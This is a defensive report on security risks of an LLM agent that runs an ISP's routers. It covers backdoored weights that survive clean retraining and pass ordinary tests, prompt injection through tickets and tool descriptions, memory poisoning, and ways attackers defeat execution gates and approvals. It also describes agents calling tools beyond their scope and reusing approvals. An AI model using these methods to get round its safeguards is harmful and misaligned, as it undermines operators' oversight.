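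Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an operator gains nothing by hiding its copy. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model still needs protection from alteration while it runs. They cite research in which removing a single critical weight ruined a model's output. An attacker could therefore disable the provider's agent without planting any sophisticated behaviour in it.

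AgenTEE runs the agent software, the model and outside applications in separate virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from the computer's operating system. Before the model's owner sends the weights, the virtual machine receiving them supplies signed evidence of the software it is running. The prototype ran on a substitute for the required hardware, which is not yet on sale, and was less than 5.15% slower than ordinary processes.

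This protects the weights on a compromised computer, but it does not help if they already contained a backdoor when the owner sent them. Comparing the downloaded file's fingerprint with the supplier's has the same limit, because it confirms only that the provider has the model the supplier published, which may itself be poisoned.

Secrecy starts to matter when an operator fine-tunes a model on its own configurations. During training, the model learns to predict each token from the text before it. For a key s that follows a piece of configuration c, training raises

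p(sᵢ | c, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

for each token sᵢ of the key. The training procedure treats a password like any other text worth predicting. Someone who later gives the model the same piece of configuration may then receive the key as its continuation.

*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) finds that even long random keys are at greater risk of extraction when they occur many times or appear beside distinctive text, such as a variable name or web address. The paper is about keys in program code, but router configurations can meet both conditions. If the provider's 200 routers share a management password, it appears 200 times, each time after the same command.

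The closest measurements come from models that write code. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) finds that these models memorise fine-tuning data, that duplicates in the data greatly increase leakage, and that smaller models are more affected. Leakage also depends on how much opening text the attacker supplies. An operator that runs a model on its own servers is likely to choose a small one, and so faces more of this risk. *Leaking LoRa* (2025) studies passwords in models tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. It starts from the premise that researchers disagree on how serious the threat is.

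None of these figures gives an extraction rate for router configurations. The provider could measure one by adding made-up keys to the training data, some once and others 10 or 200 times, and then prompting the tuned model with the commands that precede each key. It should also replace real passwords with placeholders before training. Addresses and the network's design would remain in the data, since the model could learn little without them.

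The provider can restrict who may search a runbook and can delete it when it is out of date, but it cannot do either with a single fact stored in the model's weights. Tuning may teach the model how the provider writes its configurations, but facts are easier to protect in documents that the agent searches.

### Why a prompt should hold no secrets

The system prompt contains the provider's standing instructions, such as which tools to use and when to ask for approval. An outsider who reads it learns how the agent makes decisions. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which even partial leaks made tailored prompt injection and data theft considerably easier. They give no rate, so it is unclear how much a leak helps an attacker compared with guessing at a typical prompt.

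A prompt's integrity matters more than its secrecy, because altering a prompt can do more damage than disclosing it. In *NetInjectBench*, a safety prompt cut the small models' unsafe actions under attack by more than two thirds. An attacker who deleted the safety prompt would remove that protection from every task without needing further access.

This holds only if the prompt contains nothing that must stay secret. A planted request may lead the model to repeat any text it has received, so a controller password in the prompt could reach anyone who can see the agent's answers. If a separate tool held the password and logged in for the agent, the same leak would reveal only a few working rules. The provider should be able to publish the prompt without changing any passwords.

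Copies of the prompt also exist outside the file where engineers edit it. While a model runs, it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a key-value cache, to avoid processing that text again. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that an attacker who reads this cache may be able to reconstruct the prompt, and that one who alters it may steer the model without changing the visible prompt. On a shared server, the cache therefore needs the same protection as the prompt and the tickets it was computed from.

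Tool descriptions are short texts about what each tool does and when to use it, which the model reads as part of its instructions. Chu describes how an outside tool server can make an agent leak data by hiding instructions in a description. The agent cannot tell such a server from an honest one. Chu presents this as a known threat and does not give a success rate.

A hostile ticket affects the task in which the agent reads it, whereas an altered tool description is present whenever the agent has that tool available. The tool's supplier can also change the description in an update. A provider that keeps a list of approved tools should store the exact wording of each description in it and review any difference as it would a change to a router.

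### How one false note affects later incidents

If an agent has memory, an attacker's false claim can cause harm long after the agent first reads it. Suppose a customer claims in a ticket that a certain address range belongs to the provider's own monitoring system, and the agent writes this in its notes. The engineer closes the ticket without harm. Three weeks later, an access list blocks traffic from that range, and the agent finds its note and proposes a "permit" rule. The engineer on duty sees a claim from the agent's own records, with no sign that it came from a customer.

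Chu describes MINJA, an attack that other researchers presented in 2025. The attacker sends only ordinary-looking queries and has no access to the agent's memory store. The attack planted entries in memory 98.2% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure harm, which requires a later task to retrieve the entry and the model to act on it. Chu also mentions work by Xu and colleagues in which planted entries redirected what an agent did in other tasks.

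MINJA would be harder to carry out against the provider's agent because customers cannot query it directly, but they can still write tickets that the agent may summarise in its notes. Zambare and colleagues' test with 20 false attack reports showed that altered history also changes what an agent measures, although their attacker could write to the history file directly.

Many tasks can retrieve the same note planted in an agent's memory. Suppose the model acts on the note in 2% of the tasks that retrieve it, and 50 tasks retrieve it before anyone notices. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful proposal would be about 64%, compared with 2% for a ticket that the agent reads once.

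Cleanup is also harder. Matsuoka observes that a backdoor in the weights, a false memory entry and a hostile document can all produce the same record of tool calls, although each needs a different remedy. Replacing the model does not remove a false memory entry, and neither does deleting the ticket it came from. Restoring the agent from a backup may bring the entry back. If the provider stores the source and date of every memory entry, an engineer who finds a hostile ticket can delete everything the agent derived from it.

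A memory entry can also spread between agents that share notes or message each other. Matsuoka gives a worked example with two kinds of agent and invented rates. Within either kind alone, each agent holding the entry would pass it to fewer than one other agent on average, so it would die out. Because the two kinds also pass it to each other, the combined growth factor is 1.092, and the entry spreads. Isolating the agents from outside messages and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381.

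For memory, too, integrity matters more than secrecy to an operator. Notes can leak passwords and customer details, but the operator can largely prevent this by keeping such data out of them. It cannot protect integrity the same way, because an agent with memory has to record things it learned from other people. The surest protection is to keep notes only for the length of one incident, which Bilal and colleagues recommend as the default. The operator would then lose whatever the agent learned from solving earlier faults, unless an engineer wrote it into a runbook.

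### Whether weights should rank first

One argument for ranking model weights first is that the agent uses them to produce every diagnosis and proposal. Findings on altered weights partly support this argument. Prompts did not switch off the backdoor that Haryati and Zychlinski built, training on clean data did not remove those that Boisvert and colleagues planted, and ordinary performance tests did not reveal the backdoors in either study.

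But a model can influence every proposal without having the authority to carry any of them out. Matsuoka notes that a hidden behaviour may do nothing if the agent lacks the necessary permissions, and that even a clean model can cause substantial harm if its permissions are excessive. At the example provider, a backdoored model could mislead the engineer on duty and leak whatever its tools could send out, but it could not apply an unapproved change unless the gate or the approval records also failed.

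The opposing argument ranks weights low because few attackers can reach them. Poisoning the public web weakens this argument, since anyone can publish a page that may end up in the training data. But it is a poor way to attack one particular provider, because the attacker has to publish long before the supplier trains the model, cannot be sure that the supplier will collect the pages, and has to guess what the agent will be able to do. By contrast, a customer can submit a malicious ticket at any time. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of an attack that went from a hidden implant to coordinated destruction by many agents.

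How far each argument holds depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who might alter the weights | Need for secrecy | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | The supplier, intruders there, people whose text enters the training data | Mainly the supplier's concern | Behaviour |
| Hosted and tuned on the provider's data | The same, plus anyone who can add to the tuning data | High | Tuning data, behaviour |
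| Open weights on the provider's servers | Everyone in the first row, plus whoever repackaged the model and anyone with write access to the servers | None | Origin, fingerprint, behaviour |
| Open weights tuned by the provider | All of these | High | All of these |

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned data through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the data. A network provider that rents a model is therefore still at risk if it submits poisoned tuning data.

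A network provider that uses a hosted model it has not tuned can reasonably rank the weights below tickets and credentials, because few people can reach the weights and the provider cannot inspect them. Its larger concern is that logs and tickets leave its network with every request. Matsuoka remarks that a hosting company needs no backdoor to keep what its customers send. Running the model on the provider's own servers avoids this, and a model without network access cannot send data out even if its weights contain instructions to do so.

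For self-run models, integrity deserves a higher rank, especially when the provider downloads a version that a stranger has tuned or compressed. The provider should test the model as an agent rather than a chatbot, because the one that Haryati and Zychlinski altered was harmless in conversation. The provider should give the model its real tools on a test network with fake credentials, vary the wording of the instructions, and record every outgoing connection. Haryati and Zychlinski's own checks once passed a version whose behaviour depended on the wording of the prompt, because every test had used similar wording.

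## What tests of defences show about credentials, approvals and logs

An execution gate can stop a backdoored model or a hostile ticket from changing a router by blocking the proposed change. But the gate's decision depends on other data, and an attacker who can alter that data no longer has to manipulate the model. A safeguard therefore shifts trust from what it guards to the things it relies on, which become critical assets. The defences that researchers and companies have built show which assets these are.

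### What the execution gate relies on

Bilal and colleagues define a gate with one clause for policy, Π(a) = 1, one for invariants, I(x ⊕ a) = 1, and one for evidence, Integrity(E) = 1. To get a harmful change through, an attacker has to satisfy all three, and each depends on different data.

| Clause | What the gate reads | What an attacker would alter |
|---|---|---|
| Π(a) = 1 | Policy and approval records | A standing rule, an approval, or the draft an engineer approves |
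| I(x ⊕ a) = 1 | Topology data, settings, the list of invariants | The picture of the network on which the gate tests the change |
| Integrity(E) = 1 | Telemetry, documents, and records of their origin | Every source that the gate compares, or the label that marks a source as trusted |

The gate in *NetInjectBench*, which let through no unsafe action in 240 attack runs, tested only the first clause.

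The invariant clause depends on configuration state. Suppose the gate must ensure that customer traffic never reaches the routers' management addresses. It uses the topology data to compute the paths that would exist after the change. If someone has deleted the link between router 47 and the management network from those data, the gate finds no such path and allows a rule that opens one. The clause also covers only the invariants that someone has written down. Bilal and colleagues note that even a sound gate does not guarantee a correct change if its evidence is stale, its checker has a defect, or the device does not behave as predicted.

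Blocking a good change is easier than getting a bad one through, because a change is blocked if even one clause is false. An attacker can delay an urgent repair by deleting an approval or corrupting one of several compared measurements.

The gate offers no protection if the agent can reach a router without passing through it. An agent that holds a router password could log in directly, as could anyone who stole the password from it. The gate therefore also relies on credentials, which the formula leaves out.

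### Handing changes to reviewed playbooks

One way to keep credentials away from the agent is to let it read the network but not change it. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Microsoft, where more than 20 agents work on cloud networks in hundreds of datacentres. To change a device, an agent hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook has limited write permission, and the agent has none on the devices.

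Every request must pass checks at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values passed to it, and the circumstances. A circumstance rule might allow a function only during an active incident and on at most ten devices. Each agent also works on behalf of a person, and its effective permission is an intersection:

P = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(circumstances)

At the example provider, the engineer might be allowed to change all 200 routers, the agent's role might cover only access lists, and the incident might involve router 47. The agent could then request changes only to the access lists on router 47.

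Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months of production use. The system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts it detected and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. These figures come from normal service, and nobody tested the system with hostile tickets or logs. The lack of unauthorised writes also follows largely from the design, because the agents had no authority to change devices. If a false log entry led an agent to start an approved playbook on a healthy router, the write would count as authorised. It is also unclear how many operations the system handled, because the abstract mentions thousands a day while the results table gives 450 for all agents together.

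The team's observations about refused requests are more useful to other operators. Agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because they had hallucinated capabilities, so a permission system will be tested even without an attacker. Most refusals were over individual values in a request. Malik and colleagues warn that without limits on those values, an agent with permission to query devices could list the whole network. The same leak remained in *NetInjectBench* after the researchers blocked the change tool.

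This design makes security depend on the playbooks and the permission rules. The teams that own each tool keep its rules in a version-controlled repository, and a change takes effect less than 30 seconds after a reviewer accepts it. Anyone who can get a harmful edit past that review can widen an agent's permissions almost at once. The agents can write to some telemetry and software-development services, subject to each tool's rules. A provider that copies the design should make sure the agents cannot write to the rules repository.

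Granting access only during an active incident adds little protection against outsiders, who can cause an incident. Pasquini and colleagues' attack began by setting off an alert. Tying access to a person creates a different problem, because that person must have an active session. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave agents unavailable for faults outside working hours. A provider might solve that with a permanent session, but this would bring back the standing credential that the design removed.

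### A standing key and a permission for one task

A standing administrator key gives access to every router until somebody replaces it. In the next table, the 90 days and the 30 minutes are invented. The middle row combines Malik and colleagues' ten-device rule with their eight-hour limit on temporary permission to change settings.

| Credential | Routers | May change | Valid for | Router-hours |
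|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing administrator key | 200 | Anything | 90 days | 432,000 |
| Temporary permission with a device limit | 10 | What the playbook changes | 8 hours | 80 |
| Permission for the mail-server change | 1 | One access list | 30 minutes | 0.5 |

Measuring exposure in router-hours overstates the value of short-lived keys. A thief with a script can change 200 routers within minutes, so limiting how many devices a key can reach matters far more against deliberate disruption than its expiry time. Expiry helps when a key leaks into a ticket or log and somebody finds it weeks later. The number of tasks also needs a limit, because 20 tasks of ten routers each would reach the whole network. Malik and colleagues restrict how often each agent may use each tool, which can serve this purpose.

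*Containing the Autonomous Operator* goes further and assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It describes an architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on many computers. The agent never holds a credential for the systems it manages. Its requests go to a gateway, which exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the person and the agent. Separate tool servers hold the other secrets and never return them. The Kubernetes control plane then checks each change again, which limits what an attacker can do by bypassing the gateway with a stolen token. A provider could get a similar second check by restricting the agent's account on the routers, for instance so that it can change only access lists.

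The paper reports no measurements and leaves experiments to future work. Its evaluation consists of a table that matches threats to controls, and four attacks worked through on paper. The paper also lists components the design assumes are trustworthy, including the control plane, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider, which confirms who is making a request.

As this list shows, whoever controls the service that issues short-lived permissions can issue one for each of the 200 routers, so that service has the same blast radius as the old administrator key. The provider is still better off, because the issuing service does not read tickets or logs and only a few people need access to it. The provider should protect the service at least as well as it protected the key.

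### Labels as a new critical asset

Only one of these three designs, SEAgent, has been tested against attacks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that system-wide rules decide which actions may run whatever the agent intends. Every tool has labels for properties such as the sensitivity of its action and whether its output is trusted or "unfiltered". SEAgent records how information flows between tools, documents and agents. One of its rules blocks any path from an unfiltered document store to a tool above the lowest sensitivity level.

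On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent in 39.14% of cases and against SEAgent in none. In a separate test with poisoned documents, the unprotected agent failed in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of harm, and SEAgent failed in none. Ji and colleagues say these results hold only if the labels are right.

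A language model drafted SEAgent's labels, and people corrected them. On 80 tools, the model and the people agreed on sensitivity with a score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low-sensitivity, while the people rated it moderate because it could help with phishing. If reviewers miss such an error, the rule that should cover the tool does not. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule has the same effect as one that permits the action.

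The example provider would face a harder choice, because its ticket store is unfiltered (customers write the tickets) and its change tool is highly sensitive. SEAgent's rule would block the mail-server change along with every attack, because both begin with a ticket. The provider could have SEAgent ask a person instead, but that person could choose to always allow the pattern, and a single hurried click could then permanently remove the protection from all later tickets that take the same path.

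Relabelling the ticket store as trusted would also remove it. Ji and colleagues recorded only two false alarms in a test of ordinary tasks, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. They suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this label would also let through an attack written into one of its pages.

### Why an engineer's approval is not enough

The engineer on duty at the example provider approves each change. This stops careless errors and obvious attacks, but people who receive many requests may develop approval fatigue and stop reading them, so the other safeguards are still necessary.

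Most of the evidence comes from software development. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect (some reports involved both). Some users had turned off the prompts because a session could produce hundreds. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often review prevents damage.

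Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. At the provider, that would be like approving a line of router configuration without seeing the surrounding rules, whose order determines what the line does.

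Network engineers may be more careful than software developers, since a mistake can cut off thousands of customers and many operators already have formal change procedures. Bilal and colleagues found no study devoted to how people's oversight of an operations agent changes with long use, so it is unclear how far the findings from software development apply.

A rested engineer can also approve a bad change if it looks right, as the attacker's remedy in AIOpsDoom did once the agent had added a correct version number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose an attacker writes a notice that a customer's mail servers have moved. The agent drafts a "permit" rule that matches the ticket and has the right syntax for the right router. Only the address is wrong. The engineer could find the error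 by calling the customer on a number already on file, but not by studying the draft longer.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads untrusted text. In a simulated home, the owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An instruction hidden in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned, but the attacker still got access.

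An approval can also cover more than the engineer intended. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to a fingerprint of the tool and its exact arguments and lets it expire, so nobody can use it for a different change, but the same change can still be repeated. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents can carry out one approval several times when they retry a step or resume after a crash. An approved edit that raises a BGP route's preference by 10 would raise it by 30 if it ran three times. The remedy is to count executions in a store outside the prompt, and that counter then belongs with the approval records.

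Bilal and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the exact change, its preconditions, the completed checks, a plan for trying it on a few devices first, the conditions for rollback, and links to the evidence. They advise against frequent requests that contain little information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. The provider's change-management system already has the timestamps. If the median review took four minutes in January and 40 seconds in June, and engineers approved 98% of drafts in both months, they have probably stopped reading closely. The provider could test this by occasionally submitting deliberately wrong drafts, with the gate set to block them, and counting how many the engineers catch.

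### How logs and rollback copies limit the duration of harm

When a harmful change gets through, the damage depends on how long it stays in place. That time has three parts:

T = time to notice + time to trace the cause + time to restore

The following numbers are invented, for one bad access-list change on router 47.

| Situation | Notice | Trace | Restore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and rollback copy intact | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 20 min |
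| Log missing | 10 min | 90 min | 5 min | 105 min |
| Rollback copy missing | 10 min | 5 min | 60 min | 75 min |
| Both missing | 10 min | 90 min | 60 min | 160 min |

Without the log, engineers have to work out which of the week's changes caused the fault. Without the copy of the settings, they have to rebuild them by hand, which would take 200 hours for a change to all 200 routers. An altered copy is worse than a missing one, because restoring it installs the attacker's settings while the engineers believe they have repaired the fault.

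An attacker who wants a harm to last therefore has a reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. The software computes a hash, or fingerprint, for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (entry), with 0 as the previous hash for the first entry. Suppose an attacker changes the second entry from 45 to 46.

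| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

The third entry has not changed, but its hash no longer matches, so an auditor can see that someone altered an earlier entry. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry with the same hash.

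The hash chain cannot detect every change to the log. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, and someone who deletes the latest entries leaves a shorter but valid chain. The provider can guard against both by regularly copying the latest hash to a system under a different administrator. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* acknowledges that, even if the agent cannot write to the log, an attacker may still flood the log or steer the agent to a channel that nobody records.

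A log's contents also matter. The paper's software records where each piece of information came from, who authorised each action, and how often the agent has used each approval. The researchers tested it on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults such as reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. The software found 98.3% of the violations without a false alarm. A common tracing format found 23.3% and wrongly flagged 35% of the clean runs, and a log of tool calls alone found 16.7%. The comparison favours the researchers' design, because they planted the kinds of fault that their records were meant to reveal. Still, a provider that logs only tool calls should expect to miss much of what it needs for an investigation. Speed is no reason to leave out the fuller records, since most took 12 to 22 microseconds to write.

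Rollback needs testing as well. Bilal and colleagues give the example of 40 trial changes in a simulated network, 20 of which cause a fault. If automatic rollback starts in 18 of the faulty cases and two of the healthy ones, it catches 90% of the faults and needlessly undoes 10% of the good changes. Neither figure can be worked out from the overall rollback rate of 50%.

Restoring the routers may not return the agent to its earlier state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of models that kept cached data from cancelled work. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this data changed a later decision even though the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The provider's rollback procedure therefore has to cover both the cache and the agent's notes, since false claims can survive in the notes too.

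## What outages and breaches show about configuration state

Companies and governments have described in detail the outages and breaches that occurred when parts of a network's configuration state (its running settings, intended settings, and inventory and topology data) were wrong or attackers obtained them. Most of these incidents involved no LLM, but a router applies a bad change the same way whoever sends it, so the incidents are a better guide than laboratory tests with mock tools to the damage a network operations agent could do.

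### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services disappeared from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance of the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. Staff issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, and the command took down every connection in the network. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but the tool had a bug.

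An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's domain name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, announce their location to the internet through BGP. They withdraw the announcement when they cannot reach the data centres, because that normally means their own connection is faulty. When the whole backbone went down, they all withdrew their announcements, and nobody outside could find the servers even though they were still running.

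Engineers could not log in remotely because the normal and emergency connections were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools also relied on the domain name servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them, and then restored services gradually to avoid new crashes from a surge in traffic. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, measured an outage of more than seven hours.

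The command was meant only to measure something, but a command can do more than its author intended. Limiting an agent to commands intended for diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. It is safer to give the agent a router account that cannot change settings.

Facebook's first statement, which Krebs on Security (2021) quoted, blamed configuration changes on the backbone routers. The fuller account a day later described the command but did not identify the command, the audit tool or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own audit tools have a similar fault.

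### Rogers's outage of July 2022

Rogers, a telecommunications company, lost its mobile, home and business services across Canada on 8 July 2022. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, many of whom could not reach the emergency number 9-1-1. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, gives a much fuller account than Facebook's, although the published version omits many technical details.

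Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed traffic. Staff deleted a filter to tidy up the configuration of the distribution routers, which connect customers' networks to the core. The filter had controlled which BGP routes entered OSPF, a protocol that routers use to learn routes from each other within a network. Without the filter, the distribution routers passed full internet routing tables to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and crashed.

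| Time since the deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:15 | The flood of routes has exceeded the core routers' memory |
| 2:07 | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3:56 | Rogers notifies the 9-1-1 network providers |
| About 5:00 | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to remote sites so that staff can talk to each other |
| About 14:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 15:49 | Rogers restores service to a first group of subscribers |
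| 26:17 | The outage ends |

Multiplying 12 million customers by 26 hours gives about 312 million customer-hours. The true figure is lower because service returned gradually.

Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk algorithm took account of earlier successes, and by the sixth phase it had lowered the rating to "Low". Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from a higher level.

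Five successes would have been weak evidence even if all the phases had been equally risky, because a procedure that fails 45% of the time still succeeds five times in a row in about 5% of cases (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The phases also differed, so success in the earlier ones was little evidence of what deleting a route filter would do. A provider could make the same mistake with an agent if it stopped reviewing the agent's changes after 100 correct edits to access lists and then let it edit BGP.

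Xona Partners found two other missing safeguards. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and a limit would have prevented the failure. Neither the core nor the distribution routers had automatic rollback switched on, though it is unclear whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. The staff had edited the distribution routers but the core routers crashed, so an engineer could have confirmed the change before noticing anything wrong. When the example provider's agent edits a BGP filter, it should therefore check the core routers as well as the edited one before the confirming commit.

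Finding the cause took more than half of the outage. Staff could not reach the routers that held the error logs, because the management network depended on the failed core. They had also made several changes that night and could not tell which one to undo. At first they concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms were, but the error was on the distribution routers.

Rogers has since added overload limits and a separate management network. In a July 2026 letter in the regulator's case file, the CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers repeats that it has put all the recommended measures in place.

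### What intruders learn from stolen configurations

Outages show the harm a wrong configuration can cause, while the Salt Typhoon intrusions involved stolen ones. Salt Typhoon is one of several names security companies use for hackers working for the Chinese state. The NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued jointly with agencies from twelve other countries, describes intrusions since at least 2021 that partly overlap with that group's. The intruders mainly targeted the large routers of telecommunications companies and got in through publicly known flaws.

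The intruders collected router configurations, network diagrams, inventories and supplier lists. A configuration is useful to an intruder because it describes how to reach and control other equipment.

| Found in the configuration | Use to an intruder |
|---|---|
| Weakly protected passwords | Logging in to this router and to others with the same password |
| The secret shared with the central login server | Decoding captured logins, including those of administrators |
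| Interfaces, routes and BGP neighbours | Choosing the next target, including other companies' networks reached over private links |
| Monitoring passwords that a group of routers shares | Reading, and sometimes changing, the settings of the whole group |

In at least one case, a router's configuration held the login server's secret in a form anyone can reverse. Whoever had the configuration could have decoded logins recorded from the network, even long afterwards.

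According to a US Department of Homeland Security memo obtained by a transparency group, Salt Typhoon stole 1,462 configuration files from about 70 government and infrastructure organisations between January 2023 and March 2024, or roughly 21 each (ITPro, *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*). Reuters' *US National Guard unit was ‘extensively’ hacked by Salt Typhoon in 2024* describes a separate intrusion into one state's Army National Guard, which lasted from March to December 2024. Salt Typhoon took administrator credentials and network diagrams in that intrusion, according to Defense One (2025).

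According to the memo quoted by MeriTalk, at least one of the stolen configuration files later helped the group compromise a device on another government agency's network. This is the clearest evidence that stolen configurations lead to further break-ins. It is one confirmed case among 1,462 files, but investigators can rarely prove which document helped an intruder. Even if an operator replaces stolen passwords within days, its network layout may stay the same for years.

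The example provider's agent reads configurations whenever it diagnoses a fault, so copies end up in its prompts, its notes and the audit log. Someone who obtains those copies learns much the same as someone who breaks into the routers. Bilal and colleagues recommend removing secrets before the model reads a configuration. This would protect the passwords but not the addresses and neighbours, which the agent needs to find faults.

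The agent's login also resembles one the intruders have already used. Many operators run software that regularly archives every router's configuration, and NSA reports that the intruders used the credentials of such software to find and enter other devices. A login that can read all 200 routers is valuable to an intruder even if it cannot change any of them.

### Why false intended settings are worse than false running ones

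The same intruders stole and changed configurations. They added their own addresses to access lists so they could return, cleared logs, and altered stored configuration files to hide what they had done. NSA advises operators to compare the settings running on each device with the latest authorised version, which works only if nobody has tampered with that version.

The intended configuration is the operator's master copy, usually kept on a server away from the routers. (NETCONF standards also use "intended" more narrowly, for a set of data on the device itself.) Many operators run software that compares the master copy with the configuration on the routers and corrects any difference. The outcome of an attack depends on which copy the attacker changed.

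| Running settings | Intended settings | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Correct | The software restores the correct settings |
| Correct | Altered | The software installs the attacker's settings |
| Altered | Altered in the same way | The software finds no difference |

Suppose the provider's software checks every router once an hour, and an attacker opens the login sessions on router 47 to the internet. The software closes them again within an hour, so the exposure is at most one router-hour. If the attacker instead makes the same edit in a template that all 200 routers share, the software opens the login sessions on every router at the next check. If engineers take three hours to notice and correct it, the exposure is 600 router-hours. Once the software has finished, the situation in the second row also becomes the one in the third, so later checks report that everything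 is in order.

Two common practices reduce this danger. Fewer people can usually edit the master copy than can log in to a router, and a second engineer often has to review each edit. Operators can also apply a change to a few routers first and wait to see whether anything breaks. An access list that lets in one extra address breaks nothing, so a trial on five routers would probably miss it.

Neither Facebook nor Rogers described a tampered master copy, so the argument for ranking the master copy above the running settings is based on how the software works. The closest thing to real evidence is Facebook's outage, in which a single command to a central system affected the whole backbone.

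Topology data differs from both kinds of settings because a false entry doesn't change any router by itself, but it misleads the people and programs that rely on it, such as an execution gate that computes which paths a change would open. Nothing corrects the entry automatically unless the provider regularly compares its records with what the routers report about their neighbours.

### How YANG labels restrict access to sensitive settings

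YANG modules, which describe a device's settings, can label sensitive ones, so a provider does not have to identify every sensitive setting itself. Devices enforce these labels through the NETCONF access control model (NACM), which defines two. "Default-deny-write" blocks changes to a setting unless a rule explicitly allows them, and "default-deny-all" blocks reads as well.

When an account asks for a piece of data, the device decides in this order:

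1. It finds the groups to which the account belongs.
2. It goes through the rules for those groups. The first rule that matches the data and the operation decides.
3. If no rule matches, it applies the label, if there is one.
4. If there is no label, it applies the general defaults, which allow reading and forbid writing unless the operator has changed them.

For example, the standard module for managing a device labels the secret shared with a RADIUS login server as default-deny-all, and the user authentication settings as default-deny-write. An agent with no special access rule could therefore read the router's clock settings but not that secret.

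The label on the secret protects it from NETCONF requests, but not from someone who types commands on the router or opens a file in the configuration archive, which is how the Salt Typhoon intruders obtained much of their information.

Some settings that operators would consider sensitive also lack labels. Jethanandani and colleagues warn that anyone with write access to access-list entries can let in forbidden traffic or block legitimate traffic, and that anyone with read access can plan an attack around them. But this warning is written for human readers, and their module gives the entries no NACM label. Under the general defaults, any account that can log in over NETCONF can read the access lists.

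The provider can fill the gap with rules for the agent's group, in this order:

| Data | Operation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access list for router logins | Any | Deny |
| Customer access lists | Read, change | Allow |
| BGP settings | Read | Allow |
| Everything else | Any | Deny |

These rules would allow the mail-server change but prevent the agent from editing BGP or opening the login sessions. An agent that also maintains BGP would need a separate account for that work. The rules also limit reading, which matters because topology queries in *NetInjectBench* still succeeded after the change tool was blocked.

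NACM leaves forbidden data out of its reply without returning an error. If an agent asks for all the access lists on router 47 but isn't allowed to read the one for logins, it would get only the others. It might conclude that the router has no access list for logins and propose adding one. The provider should therefore tell the agent which parts of the configuration it cannot see.

Access rules don't prevent mistakes in permitted edits. The agent could still remove the wrong line from a customer's access list, so the provider also needs to check what the change does.

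### Errors in policy that need no attacker

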